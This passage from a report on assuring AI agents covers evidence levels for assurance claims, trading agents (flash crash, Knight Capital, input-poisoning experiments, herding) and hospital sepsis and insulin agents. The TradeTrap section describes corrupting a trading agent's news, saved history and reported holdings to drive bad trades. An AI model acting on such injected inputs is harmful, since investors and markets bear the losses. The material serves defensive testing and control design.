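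Some evidence doesn't depend on the agent's behavior. For example, the test of the assistant's mail credential doesn't involve the model, so its result holds even if the agent behaves differently in tests than in deployment.

### Asserted, validated and verified

An outsider who reads an assurance claim needs to know what kind of evidence supports it. Hsu and colleagues define three levels.

| Level | What happens | What the profile can claim |
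|---|---|---|
| 1, asserted | The institution compiles its documents and settings, and a named owner signs the result. Nobody runs the agent. | What the institution believes it has deployed |
| 2, validated | The institution tests the agent in its own environment. | No critical control failed under the tested conditions |
| 3, verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests there and signs a report. | The same, on the word of someone outside the institution |

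Each of the four parts of a deployment's scope gets its own level, and the overall level is the lowest of them. If an outside assessor has verified an agent's actions and controls but the bank has only asserted the agent's operating domain, the whole profile is at level 1. This prevents strong evidence about one part from concealing weak evidence about another.

The profile also has "floors", which are conditions the agent must meet whatever its average score. In one example, the floors for an agent that investigates financial crime include never fabricating facts in the reports it drafts and never trying to close a case itself. The institution should set these floors before testing, since it might otherwise choose ones the agent has already met.

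A separate label marks agents that an independent assessor has tested in a shared environment with hidden scenarios. The results can be compared across institutions, but they provide no extra assurance about how an agent behaves in its own bank.

A higher level doesn't always mean more evidence. If an outside assessor repeats the firm's 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate from those runs is still about 1%. The assessor's independence reduces the risk that the firm chose easy tests or overlooked failures.

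### Changes that void a claim

A claim applies to the deployment as it was when someone tested it. Hsu and colleagues say that these changes would ordinarily void a profile:

- a new operating domain
- a class of action with more serious consequences
- the removal of a critical control
- new access or a new owner
- new ways for agents to pass tasks to one another
- a change to the model or harness that could alter the behavior tested

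The profile also expires after a set period, one month in both of their worked examples. They suggest an institution could instead revoke every profile automatically at fixed intervals unless someone confirms it with new information. That would help with changes nobody noticed, such as an update by the company that hosts the model.

Hsu and colleagues have not settled which changes need a full new evaluation and which need only some of the tests repeated, but the table of questions is a reasonable starting point. When the accountancy firm's assistant becomes able to save attachments to shared folders, the firm has to add questions about that action and repeat the tests for leaks, but it can probably keep its results on time zones. A new model could affect every answer that depends on the model's judgement, but not the chat tool's block on messages to guests, as long as the tool stays the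 same.

The profile is still a working draft without a track record. Hsu and colleagues plan pilots to find out whether the tests reveal problems the institutions didn't already know about, and whether those findings justify the cost. Nobody yet knows which of the profile's measures predict real incidents, so a bank can't assume an agent with a verified profile will have fewer incidents than one without.

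## Worked case: an agent that trades in financial markets

Suppose an investment firm wants a language model agent to buy and sell shares in large US companies. The firm's deployment record would list four main perception channels, and each can omit something that affects the outcome.

| Channel | What the agent receives | What it may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | The most recent trades | The price the agent's own order will get |
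| Order book | Other traders' standing offers to buy and sell | Offers that traders are about to withdraw |
| News | Company filings, press reports and social media posts | Whether a report is true |
| Own positions | The shares and cash in the account | Trades completed since the last update |

The agent can send an order or cancel one. A market order trades immediately at whatever price is available, while a limit order sets the worst price the agent will accept. A cancellation works only if nobody has taken the order yet. After that, the firm can reverse the trade only by making the opposite one at whatever price is then available.

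Markets are a difficult operating environment, partly because prices move faster than a language model can reason. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which language models act as analysts, traders and risk managers. Even in its fastest configuration, it took more than four minutes to reach a decision, by which time its starting prices were out of date.

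Other people can also profit from misleading the agent. A fraudster can sell borrowed shares, publish a false story about the company, and buy the shares back after the price falls. In 2000, a fake press release cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

The agent's own trades also change the market. A large sale lowers the price, which the agent then receives as new information. An agent that sells whenever prices fall can therefore react to its own sale by selling more.

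### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US futures and share trading. The commissions themselves expressed no view on its conclusions.

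At 2:32 p.m., a fund company that Mother Jones (2010) identifies as Waddell & Reed Financial began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, according to the staff report passage reproduced by TraderPlanet. The company wanted to protect the shares it owned against a further fall. Its program was designed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

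The company had made a similar sale within the previous year, using some manual trading and a program that also took account of price and time. According to The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*, the first 75,000 contracts of that sale took five hours, or about 250 a minute. On 6 May, the company sold about 35,000 in less than 14 minutes, or at least 2,500 a minute.

Trading volume was a poor guide to how fast the program should sell, because its own sales added to the volume. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within moments, bought the first contracts it sold and then traded many of them again. CNNMoney (2010) reports that the program responded to the higher volume by sending more sell orders.

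A simple model shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose other traders would exchange *B* contracts a minute without the program, and each contract it sells changes hands *k* more times. Once volume settles:

volume = B ÷ (1 − 0.09 × (1 + k))

If *B* is 10,000, the results are as follows.

| Further trades per contract sold | Total volume a minute | Program's sales a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,000 | 990 |
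| 5 | 21,700 | 1,960 |
| 8 | 52,600 | 4,740 |

If traders resell each contract more than about ten times, volume never levels off, and the program sells faster and faster until it has nothing left to sell. The model leaves out prices and the time that resales take, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't reconstruct the day's events.

Share indices were already down more than 4%. They fell another 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the staff's executive summary, reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Some shares traded for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000.

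The program's role in the crash is disputed. The exchange where the contracts trade replied that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. It also argued that market sentiment was clear well before the sale began. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official explanation had not convinced everyone in the industry.

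The sale's share of volume is a weak defence, because a contract that changes hands ten times is counted ten times, even though only the original seller has permanently reduced its holding. The staff found that the sale produced the largest change in any trader's daily net position in E-Mini contracts so far that year. But the same company had sold as many contracts before without a crash, so the size of the sale can't be the whole explanation. The evidence best supports the narrower claim that selling at this pace was dangerous in a market already short of buyers.

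The falling price was observable on every trader's screen, but nobody had connected it to the program. The program also had no stated operating domain and would have followed the same rule on a calm day and in a panic.

### Knight Capital in August 2012

At the broker Knight Capital, the missing input was information about the firm's own trades. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the case, and Knight neither admitted nor denied its findings. Knight's automated router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router's code still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted how many shares it had already bought or sold for each customer, and did not check whether Power Peg still worked without it.

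In July 2012, Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, or software switch, that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on 1 August, orders with that flag started Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg kept sending orders because it no longer received the count that would have made it stop.

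Another part of Knight's system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS. The router made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. By then, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight's trades also led some other investors to get worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some to get better ones. In 37 stocks, those trades made up more than half the volume while prices moved by more than 10%.

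Knight had received a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to customers' orders. Their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit or sound an alarm, and it gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy.

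That account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions eventually totalled about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, the account passed its limit in less than a second. According to the exposure formula, faster detection by staff could have reduced the loss, but only an automatic block could have kept it small.

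The SEC also found that Knight didn't compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. This check requires no judgement about markets. If a customer asks to buy 500 shares, software can block the purchase of a 501st, whether the fault lies in an old function or a language model. Knight had a price limit, but it didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

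### False news and false records

Newer experiments test what happens when somebody deliberately corrupts an agent's inputs. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested an adaptive agent, which chooses its own tools and next steps, and a procedural one, which follows a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. Each agent had $5,000 to trade about 100 stocks from the NASDAQ-100 index over one month of recorded prices.

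The researchers corrupted one input at a time. They planted false news stories without changing the prices, added invented trades to the agent's saved history, or falsified the agent's current holdings whenever it looked them up. The table shows each agent's return for the month.

| Input | Adaptive agent | Procedural agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing falsified, no added news | 7.8% | 0.9–1.0% |
| Real news added | 11.6% | Not reported |
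| False news added | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| False trades in the saved history | 1.9% | −0.2% |
| False current holdings | 9.8% | −61.0% |

The worst result came from showing the agents false holdings. The procedural agent was always shown a positive holding in a stock, so it kept trying to sell. Because short selling was allowed, it built up short positions worth more than six times its capital while the market rose. The adaptive agent was always shown a holding of zero, so it bought more of the same stock after every purchase, much as Knight's router kept trading because it had no record of completed trades.

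False news was less damaging to the procedural agent, though the size of the effect is unclear. Yan and colleagues describe its 5.8% return as close to the result without tampering, but in their other tables that result is 1% or less. False news lowered the adaptive agent's return by about 6.3 percentage points compared with real news, and a false history lowered it by about 5.9 points compared with an accurate one. False records therefore aren't always worse for returns than false news.

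False records of an agent's holdings are harder to contain than false stories. If an agent may hold at most 300 shares of a company, a false story can't make it buy more than that. But if the software checks the limit against a record that falsely shows no shares, the agent can keep buying past 300. The check should use the broker's record of completed trades, and the agent should stop trading if its own record differs from the broker's.

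An agent can also lose track of its holdings without anyone altering them. In another test, Yan and colleagues replaced the price feed with one that showed a false crash and rebound. The adaptive agent bought during the crash and sold everything the next day. A day later, it wrongly counted nine Apple shares among its holdings and made no trades.

### What a backtest leaves out

These results come from backtests, which replay past prices that don't respond to the agent's orders. This matters little for a $5,000 account, but an agent with $50 million might push up the price of what it is buying. TradeTrap also left out fees and the difference between the expected price and the one an order gets. When TradeTrap reversed cues in the adaptive agent's instructions, the agent's trades rose from 47 to 391, and the results don't include the costs of those 344 extra trades.

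One month is also too short to judge a trading strategy. Compounded over a year, the adaptive agent's 7.8% would become a return of almost 150%, which is unrealistic. Rising prices that month also hid a serious fault. False holdings raised the adaptive agent's return from 7.8% to 9.8%, so a tester who looked only at profit would have counted the corrupted agent as an improvement. But its largest single holding also grew from 39% of the portfolio to 63%.

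A language model may also recognise a test event from its training data. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House and an injury to Barack Obama. When Wang and Saxena showed Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash the original message, it sold in 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the message a hoax. When they replaced Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96%. The model had apparently recognised the 2013 hoax and would be much less likely to detect an unfamiliar one.

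### Agents that are safe alone but unsafe together

Even an agent that passes every individual test can contribute to a crash if many others act the same way. Suppose 400 agents each sell in 10% of trading periods. If they decide independently, about 40 sell in a typical period, and the number rarely exceeds 60. If they share a model and a news feed and always make the same choice, all 400 sell in 10% of periods and none sell in the rest, although each agent's own record looks the same as if they had decided independently.

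Wang and Saxena tested how similar three models' decisions are. They told GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash that they held 300 shares of a company, then showed them an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold in every case. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares. Each sale may be a reasonable precaution for one investor.

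The researchers then used these decisions in a simulated market for a single stock worth $100. Each agent managed 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. Other traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100.

A steady sale of 200 shares a second should therefore push the price down by about $2.50, and the researchers measured a fall of 2.6%. When the false report appeared, 200 agents together sold an average of about 233 shares a second, which by the same arithmetic should cause a fall of about 2.9%. But with DeepSeek, the price fell by at least 5% in 92% of runs.

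The fall was larger because, in the simulation, each agent sold its whole position in one order, and each sale moved the price further when the market was already volatile. When the researchers removed the effect of volatility, or had agents split each sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash. With 400 agents, the price still crashed every time after either change, because their average rate of selling was enough to cause a fall of almost 6%.

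The number of agents needed for a crash therefore depends heavily on the assumptions. In a market five times deeper, a crash took up to 1,500 agents. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of the accounts with AI trading agents that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. But those accounts would all have to hold the same stock and react like one model, and nobody has published evidence that they do.

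Agents can also learn to act together without sharing a model or reading the same news. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this in simulated markets where programs learned to trade by trial and error. The programs kept their profits above the competitive level without communicating or being told to cooperate. Sometimes each learned to trade cautiously because aggressive trading made the others do the same, which reduced everyone's profits. In other conditions, a shared bias in how they learned led them to give up on aggressive strategies after a few unlucky results. These programs were much simpler than language models, so the study shows that agents can learn to coordinate, but not how often they will.

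### Whether richer information makes agents differ

Agents built on language models might be less likely than older trading programs to rush to buy or sell at the same time, because they can use far more information. Programs that receive only prices and volume have little basis for trading differently from one another. Agents that also read company filings, client instructions and local news might reach different conclusions, so some would buy while others sold.

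Some of Wang and Saxena's results support this. When prices fell without any news, Luna never sold, while DeepSeek often sold after large falls and Gemini sometimes bought. Luna also held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about the Associated Press hoax and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. It usually replied that the news needed confirmation.

Giving the agents five different investor personalities, such as a retiree or a day trader, reduced crashes among 200 DeepSeek agents to 4% of runs. But with 400 agents, every run still crashed. The personalities also led some Luna agents to follow price trends, which deepened a separate, outside crash. Mixing the three models hardly helped after the false report, because all three tended to sell.

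Extra information makes agents act differently from one another only if they receive different information or interpret it differently. A news service that every agent reads makes them act more alike. Wang and Saxena also cite research in which more capable models acted more alike after reading the same misleading commentary, so better models may not solve the problem.

Varying the agents' timing prevented more crashes than varying their models. When agents made decisions at intervals ranging from one to ten minutes, instead of all using four-minute intervals, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 caused one in 97%. A firm can easily vary its agent's timing, but this only raises the number of agents the market can absorb.

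### Order limits, kill switches and trading pauses

Trading firms already have controls that work whatever an agent decides. In the US, SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers to block erroneous orders and any that exceed preset credit or capital limits. European rules require similar checks and a kill switch that can cancel any or all orders that have not yet traded.

The market access rule already applied to Knight in 2012, and the firm later paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. A written limit is therefore weak evidence that the software enforces it. An assessor can check by sending an order just above the limit through a test connection and confirming that the software refuses the order.

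A kill switch stops new trades but doesn't reverse those already made. If Knight had used one after 20 minutes, it would still have owned a large portfolio it didn't want. The safe state for a trading agent is therefore to place no new orders, and the firm needs someone who knows how to manage the remaining positions.

Wang and Saxena tested several controls on 400 simulated DeepSeek agents. A freeze blocked new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall, without waiting for the language model. The firm's limits capped each position at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading after it had lost 3%. The table shows the average deepest price fall after the false report, after a moderate sale by an outside trader, and in a crash about the size of the one in 2010.

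| Control | False report | Moderate sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| A second source must confirm the news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Firm's position and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange's trading pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

Checking the news removed the effect of the false report but did not help when the agents were reacting to prices. Checking may also be less effective in practice, since a second news site can copy the first. In the simulation, when the check missed the false story for half of the 400 agents, the price still crashed in 88% of runs.

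The exchange never paused trading after the false report. US exchanges keep the price of a large stock within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes, and pause trading if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. The agents' sales arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. A pause based on price alone also can't block a faulty agent's orders before they reach the exchange.

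Stop-loss orders, a familiar control that automatically sells a holding once its price falls to a set level, made matters much worse. When the agents used stop-losses at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 tests, because each sale pushed the price low enough to trigger other agents' stop-losses. Stopping the agent from trading avoided this chain of sales.

Halting can also lose money, because the investor keeps shares that may continue to fall. The simulation favours halting, since its other traders always bring the price back to the stock's true value. Even when the researchers lowered that value by 8%, agents that sold without controls pushed the price too low, and their investors did worse than those who held. But a real company can keep losing value for weeks, so a person has to review the position after the halt.

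The freeze also stopped trading when nothing was wrong. In a calm hour, it halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. A higher threshold reduced false halts, and in these tests the freeze and limits together still prevented almost all the extra damage.

Wang and Saxena found no such freeze in any of the 15 academic trading designs they reviewed. None of the seven designs with released code enforced a position limit or stop-loss outside the language model. These are research prototypes, and none of the released programs can place an order with a broker, so the review provides little evidence about the controls at commercial brokers. A firm that connects one of the prototypes to an account would have to add its own controls.

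### Supervision and its gaps

US banks follow supervisors' guidance on how to test and oversee the models they use. According to Hsu and colleagues, the April 2026 version from federal banking agencies, SR 26-2, does not cover generative or agentic AI. They argue that this has worsened an existing problem: regulators lack a shared vocabulary for discussing agents with banks and have limited ability to compare them. Hsu and colleagues designed their own profile to fill this gap, so they have a reason to emphasize it, but the lead author also has relevant experience as a former acting head of a US banking regulator.

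The market access rule still covers an agent's orders, because it applies whether a person, a simple program or a language model chose the trade. But there is no agreed standard for testing the agent's judgement. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures, which suggests that many banks have not filled this gap themselves.

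Herding is a different problem because every order can obey the rules. If 400 customers each sell 300 shares they own, none of them exceeds a credit limit. A broker might notice that the orders came from similar agents, but it can't see orders placed through other brokers. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chair about correlated decisions by AI trading agents. The Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown.

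UK authorities have begun to look for early signs. In a project with the Bank of England, Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, tracked public tools that let agents make payments. The number of MCP servers with such tools grew about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Public agent tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools appear to have grown about as fast as the market overall.

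The count is rough and leaves out banks' private systems. Human reviewers agreed with the language model's payment labels 83% of the time, and many of the tools transfer cryptocurrency rather than trade shares. Stein suggests that authorities could also measure what share of transactions agents make, whether this activity is concentrated in certain markets or times of day, and how closely agents' actions match. Those figures would be much more direct evidence about herding than the number of available tools.

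### The assessor's questions

For the investment firm's agent, the hazard analysis method described earlier produces questions about each order that could cause a loss. The most important questions are about facts the language model may not receive and limits it must not be able to change.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| How old can a price be when the order reaches the market? | Time stamps from the price feed to the broker, measured on busy days |
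| Does the agent know what it owns? | Falsify its holdings in a test account and confirm that a mismatch with the broker's record stops trading |
| Can one false story cause a sale? | Invented stories that the model can't remember, including some copied by a second outlet |
| Do its own trades affect its next decision? | A simulated market that responds to orders, with larger and larger positions |
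| Can it trade more than the firm asked? | Send an order for one share too many directly to the broker's software |
| Does it slow down or stop when buyers disappear? | Replay a sharp fall with high volume and few standing offers |
| How much can it lose before trading stops? | The broker's enforced limits and a timed test of the kill switch, including at lunchtime |
| What happens after a halt? | A drill in which staff find every open order and position and decide what to do with them |
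| What if many other agents make the same choice? | Simulations with hundreds of copies, mixed models and different timing |

The last question is the hardest for the firm to answer, because none of the agent's inputs show how many other traders use the same model and news feed. The firm can ask its broker and the company that hosts the model, but neither sees the whole market. Until regulators collect that information, the firm should assume when setting position limits that other agents will try to sell at the same moment, and that its own agent won't get the price it last saw.

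## Worked case: agents that monitor and treat patients

Suppose a hospital uses two agents. The sepsis agent reads patients' records and can only alert staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The insulin agent measures the glucose of a patient with diabetes and controls the pump that delivers insulin. Both are simple programs compared with a language model, but an assessor can record them in the same way.

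| | Sepsis agent | Insulin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perception channels | Vital signs, test results, medication records | A glucose sensor under the skin |
| Actions | Alert a nurse or doctor | Add insulin, reduce it or stop it |
| Who decides on treatment | The nurse or doctor | The software, for most of the day |
| What it may not detect | An infection nobody has tested for | A sensor that reads too high or too low |
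| Undoing a mistake | Staff dismiss the alert | Nobody can take the insulin out again |

An agent that only alerts staff can still cause harm. A false alert takes a nurse away from another patient, and the absence of an alert may reassure staff about a patient who is getting worse.

### Predicting sepsis from hospital records

Sepsis is a good candidate for automatic alerts because early treatment saves lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates each hour of delay with a 4% increase in mortality.

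Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model turns entries in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a set threshold.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model, covering 38,455 hospital stays (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). They measured how well the model's scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.63.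 Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* gives Epic's own figures as 76% to 83%. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

Epic and the study had defined sepsis differently. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a study author who says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it relied on billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A billing code may show that a patient had sepsis at some point during a stay but not when, and a warning is useful only if it comes early enough to act on.

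Other tests of this first version gave mixed results. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Researchers at Northwell Health later pooled the published tests of Epic's tools and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, according to TechTarget. These results still matter because more than 100 healthcare organisations were using the first version in August 2025.

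### How many alerts are correct

A sepsis model can catch a third of cases even though most of its alerts are false, because most patients don't have sepsis. Suppose 7% of patients have it. The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it catches, is 33%. Its specificity, the share of other patients for whom it correctly raises no alert, is 83%. These rates give the following results for 1,000 patients.

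| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alerts are correct, or about 13%, which is close to the 12% that the Michigan researchers measured. In general:

share of alerts that are correct = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

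The formula also shows how much different improvements would help. If the model caught every case of sepsis but raised as many false alerts as before, 31% of its alerts would be correct. If it still caught only a third of cases but its specificity rose to 95%, the share would be 33%. On a ward where only 2% of patients have sepsis, less than 4% of the original model's alerts would be correct. A figure from one hospital, or even one ward, therefore may not apply to another.

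### Predictions that arrive after staff have acted

Even a correct alert may be useless if staff already suspect sepsis. Hospital records contain clinicians' decisions as well as facts about the patient. A doctor who suspects an infection may order antibiotics, a blood culture and a lactate test. A model trained on past records can learn that patients with these orders often turn out to have sepsis. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input.

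Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2 p.m., the model's score passes the threshold at 2:45, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 6 p.m. A test that counts back from 6 p.m. would credit the model with more than three hours' warning, even though the alert came 45 minutes after the doctor ordered treatment.

A fairer test excludes any score the model produced after treatment began. Dutta and colleagues report that when Kamran and colleagues had earlier tested the first version this way, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Most of the model's apparent skill had come from the excluded scores.

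Removing antibiotics from the inputs doesn't fully solve the problem. A lactate result exists only because someone ordered the test, so its presence in the record can reveal that someone suspected an infection, whatever the result is. The model can also miss an infection that nobody suspects, because the patient may have few test results for it to use.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They also ran the first version silently on the same patients for comparison. For each health system, they chose the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

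| Health system | AUROC | Flagged visits that involved sepsis | Alerts per sepsis case in the next 12 hours | Median lead over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 35 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 26 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 22 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 21 | 3.2 hours |

The new version did better than the old one on every measure at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis. The new version kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90.

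The model's alerts had the longest lead over clinicians at Michigan, the site with the lowest AUROC. This may be because only 39% of Michigan's sepsis cases began in the emergency department. Sepsis that begins later in a hospital stay tends to be more complex and harder to predict, and doctors may also take longer to recognise it. At Emory, most patients with sepsis already had it in the emergency department, so the model was more accurate but staff recognised the cases soon afterwards. The AUROC therefore doesn't show how much a hospital would gain from the alerts. The median lead times also don't show how many alerts had no lead. In Oregon, about a quarter of the correct alerts came no earlier than the clinicians' first orders.

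Epic advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores until a complete blood count, a routine blood test, is available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition within the first hour and before that test, and the researchers excluded them from their analysis. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it catches about 42% of all sepsis cases there. The model's operating domain therefore begins only once the blood count is available, and a hospital with a slow laboratory will spend more time outside that domain.

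Dutta and colleagues tested the same version in nine Massachusetts hospitals without showing the scores to staff, so alerts couldn't influence treatment. They judged the scores against three common definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under one definition and 0.89 under the one that Epic's model was trained to predict. But a larger share of alerts was correct under the second definition (11% against 7%), because more patients met it. A hospital that compared models by AUROC alone could choose the one with more false alerts.

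The paper concludes that the model didn't get significantly worse when scores from after clinicians had recognised sepsis were excluded. This holds when the cutoff is the first blood culture or antibiotic order. But when the cutoff is the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Part of this drop may reflect a change in which patients remained in the analysis, since another measure of accuracy improved, but the drop is too large to ignore.

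The patient's hidden state affects the evaluations as well as the model, because neither evaluation can count patients whose sepsis nobody noticed. Both use the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires clinicians to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient who died of an untreated infection would count as not having sepsis, and an alert about that patient would count as false.

### Alarm fatigue

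Staff who receive many false alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. People who approve an agent's actions all day can become habituated in a similar way, but the agent's errors directly cause alarm fatigue.

Even a good model can produce many alerts. At the threshold that Dutta and colleagues found best balanced, 21% of visits produced an alert. Over the 168 days of the study, that averaged about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals, about 29 of whom had sepsis. If a nurse needed ten minutes to check each patient, the checks would take about 42 hours of nursing time a day, or nearly an hour and a half for each case found. They might be worth that time if the alerts led to earlier treatment, but not if staff already knew about most of the cases.

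The calculation assumes one alert per patient, but the model scores each patient 96 times a day, and a score that stays above the threshold could trigger dozens of alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) points out that many studies consider only each patient's highest score, which leaves out repeated alerts. In Wong and colleagues' results from Michigan, about one in eight flagged visits involved sepsis, but only one in 35 individual alerts came in the 12 hours before sepsis began.

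Hospitals can silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were false. Silencing can also hide a real deterioration, for example if the first alert is false and the patient develops sepsis five hours later.

Because of alarm fatigue, a more sensitive alert threshold can help fewer patients. If a threshold catches 80% of sepsis cases but produces so many false alerts that staff follow up only half of all alerts, they reach 40% of patients with sepsis. If a stricter threshold catches 50% of cases and staff follow up 90% of its alerts, they reach 45%. A hospital can measure its own follow-up by recording how often staff open an alert, how soon they see the patient and whether they change the treatment.

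These records would show whether staff respond, but not whether more patients survive. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests Epic's model improved outcomes. That study identified sepsis cases from billing codes and found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alerts began than before. Greater awareness of sepsis could have led staff to record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved nobody.

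### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

An alert also depends on the sensors that supply the record. A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a fingertip and estimates blood oxygen from how much of each passes through. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light, and the device can read too high on darker skin. Studies comparing oximeter readings with blood samples have found that oximeters miss low oxygen more often in Black patients than in white patients.

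A small error can decide whether an alarm sounds. Suppose staff set the alarm for readings below 90%, and two patients both have a true oxygen level of 87%. The device reads one point too high for the first patient and four points too high for the second, so it displays 88% for the first, which triggers the alarm, and 91% for the second, which does not. The average error across all patients might look acceptable because most of them have small errors like the first patient's.

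Software can't easily correct this error, since the oximeter doesn't report the patient's skin colour. Race in the hospital record is a poor substitute because skin colour varies widely within any racial group. Raising the alarm threshold to 94% for everyone would catch the second patient but cause more false alarms for the first.

A sepsis model that uses vital signs may inherit the same error. Wong and colleagues found no sign that Epic's new version was disproportionately worse for any racial group. That is reassuring, but their test could miss the error if it defined organ damage using the same oximeter readings as the model.

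The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, acknowledges that oximeters differ somewhat in accuracy between people with lighter and darker skin. In January 2025, it published draft guidance that recommends how makers should test oximeters. According to Undark (2025), the draft also recommends a label for oximeters that have proved accurate across a range of skin tones and proposes a public list of those devices. The FDA expects some existing devices to meet the new criteria without major changes.

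The FDA has not yet finalized the draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version is a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year, so the FDA will publish it if resources permit. Medtronic says the FDA has already cleared its new oximeter technology, which it designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. That is the company's own description, so a hospital should ask for the test results for each skin tone group. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* advises people at home to watch their symptoms and not rely only on the device.

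If the agent stays silent, staff may still notice that the patient is short of breath. An agent that controlled the oxygen supply could do more damage, because it might take the false reading of 91% as a sign of recovery and turn the oxygen down.

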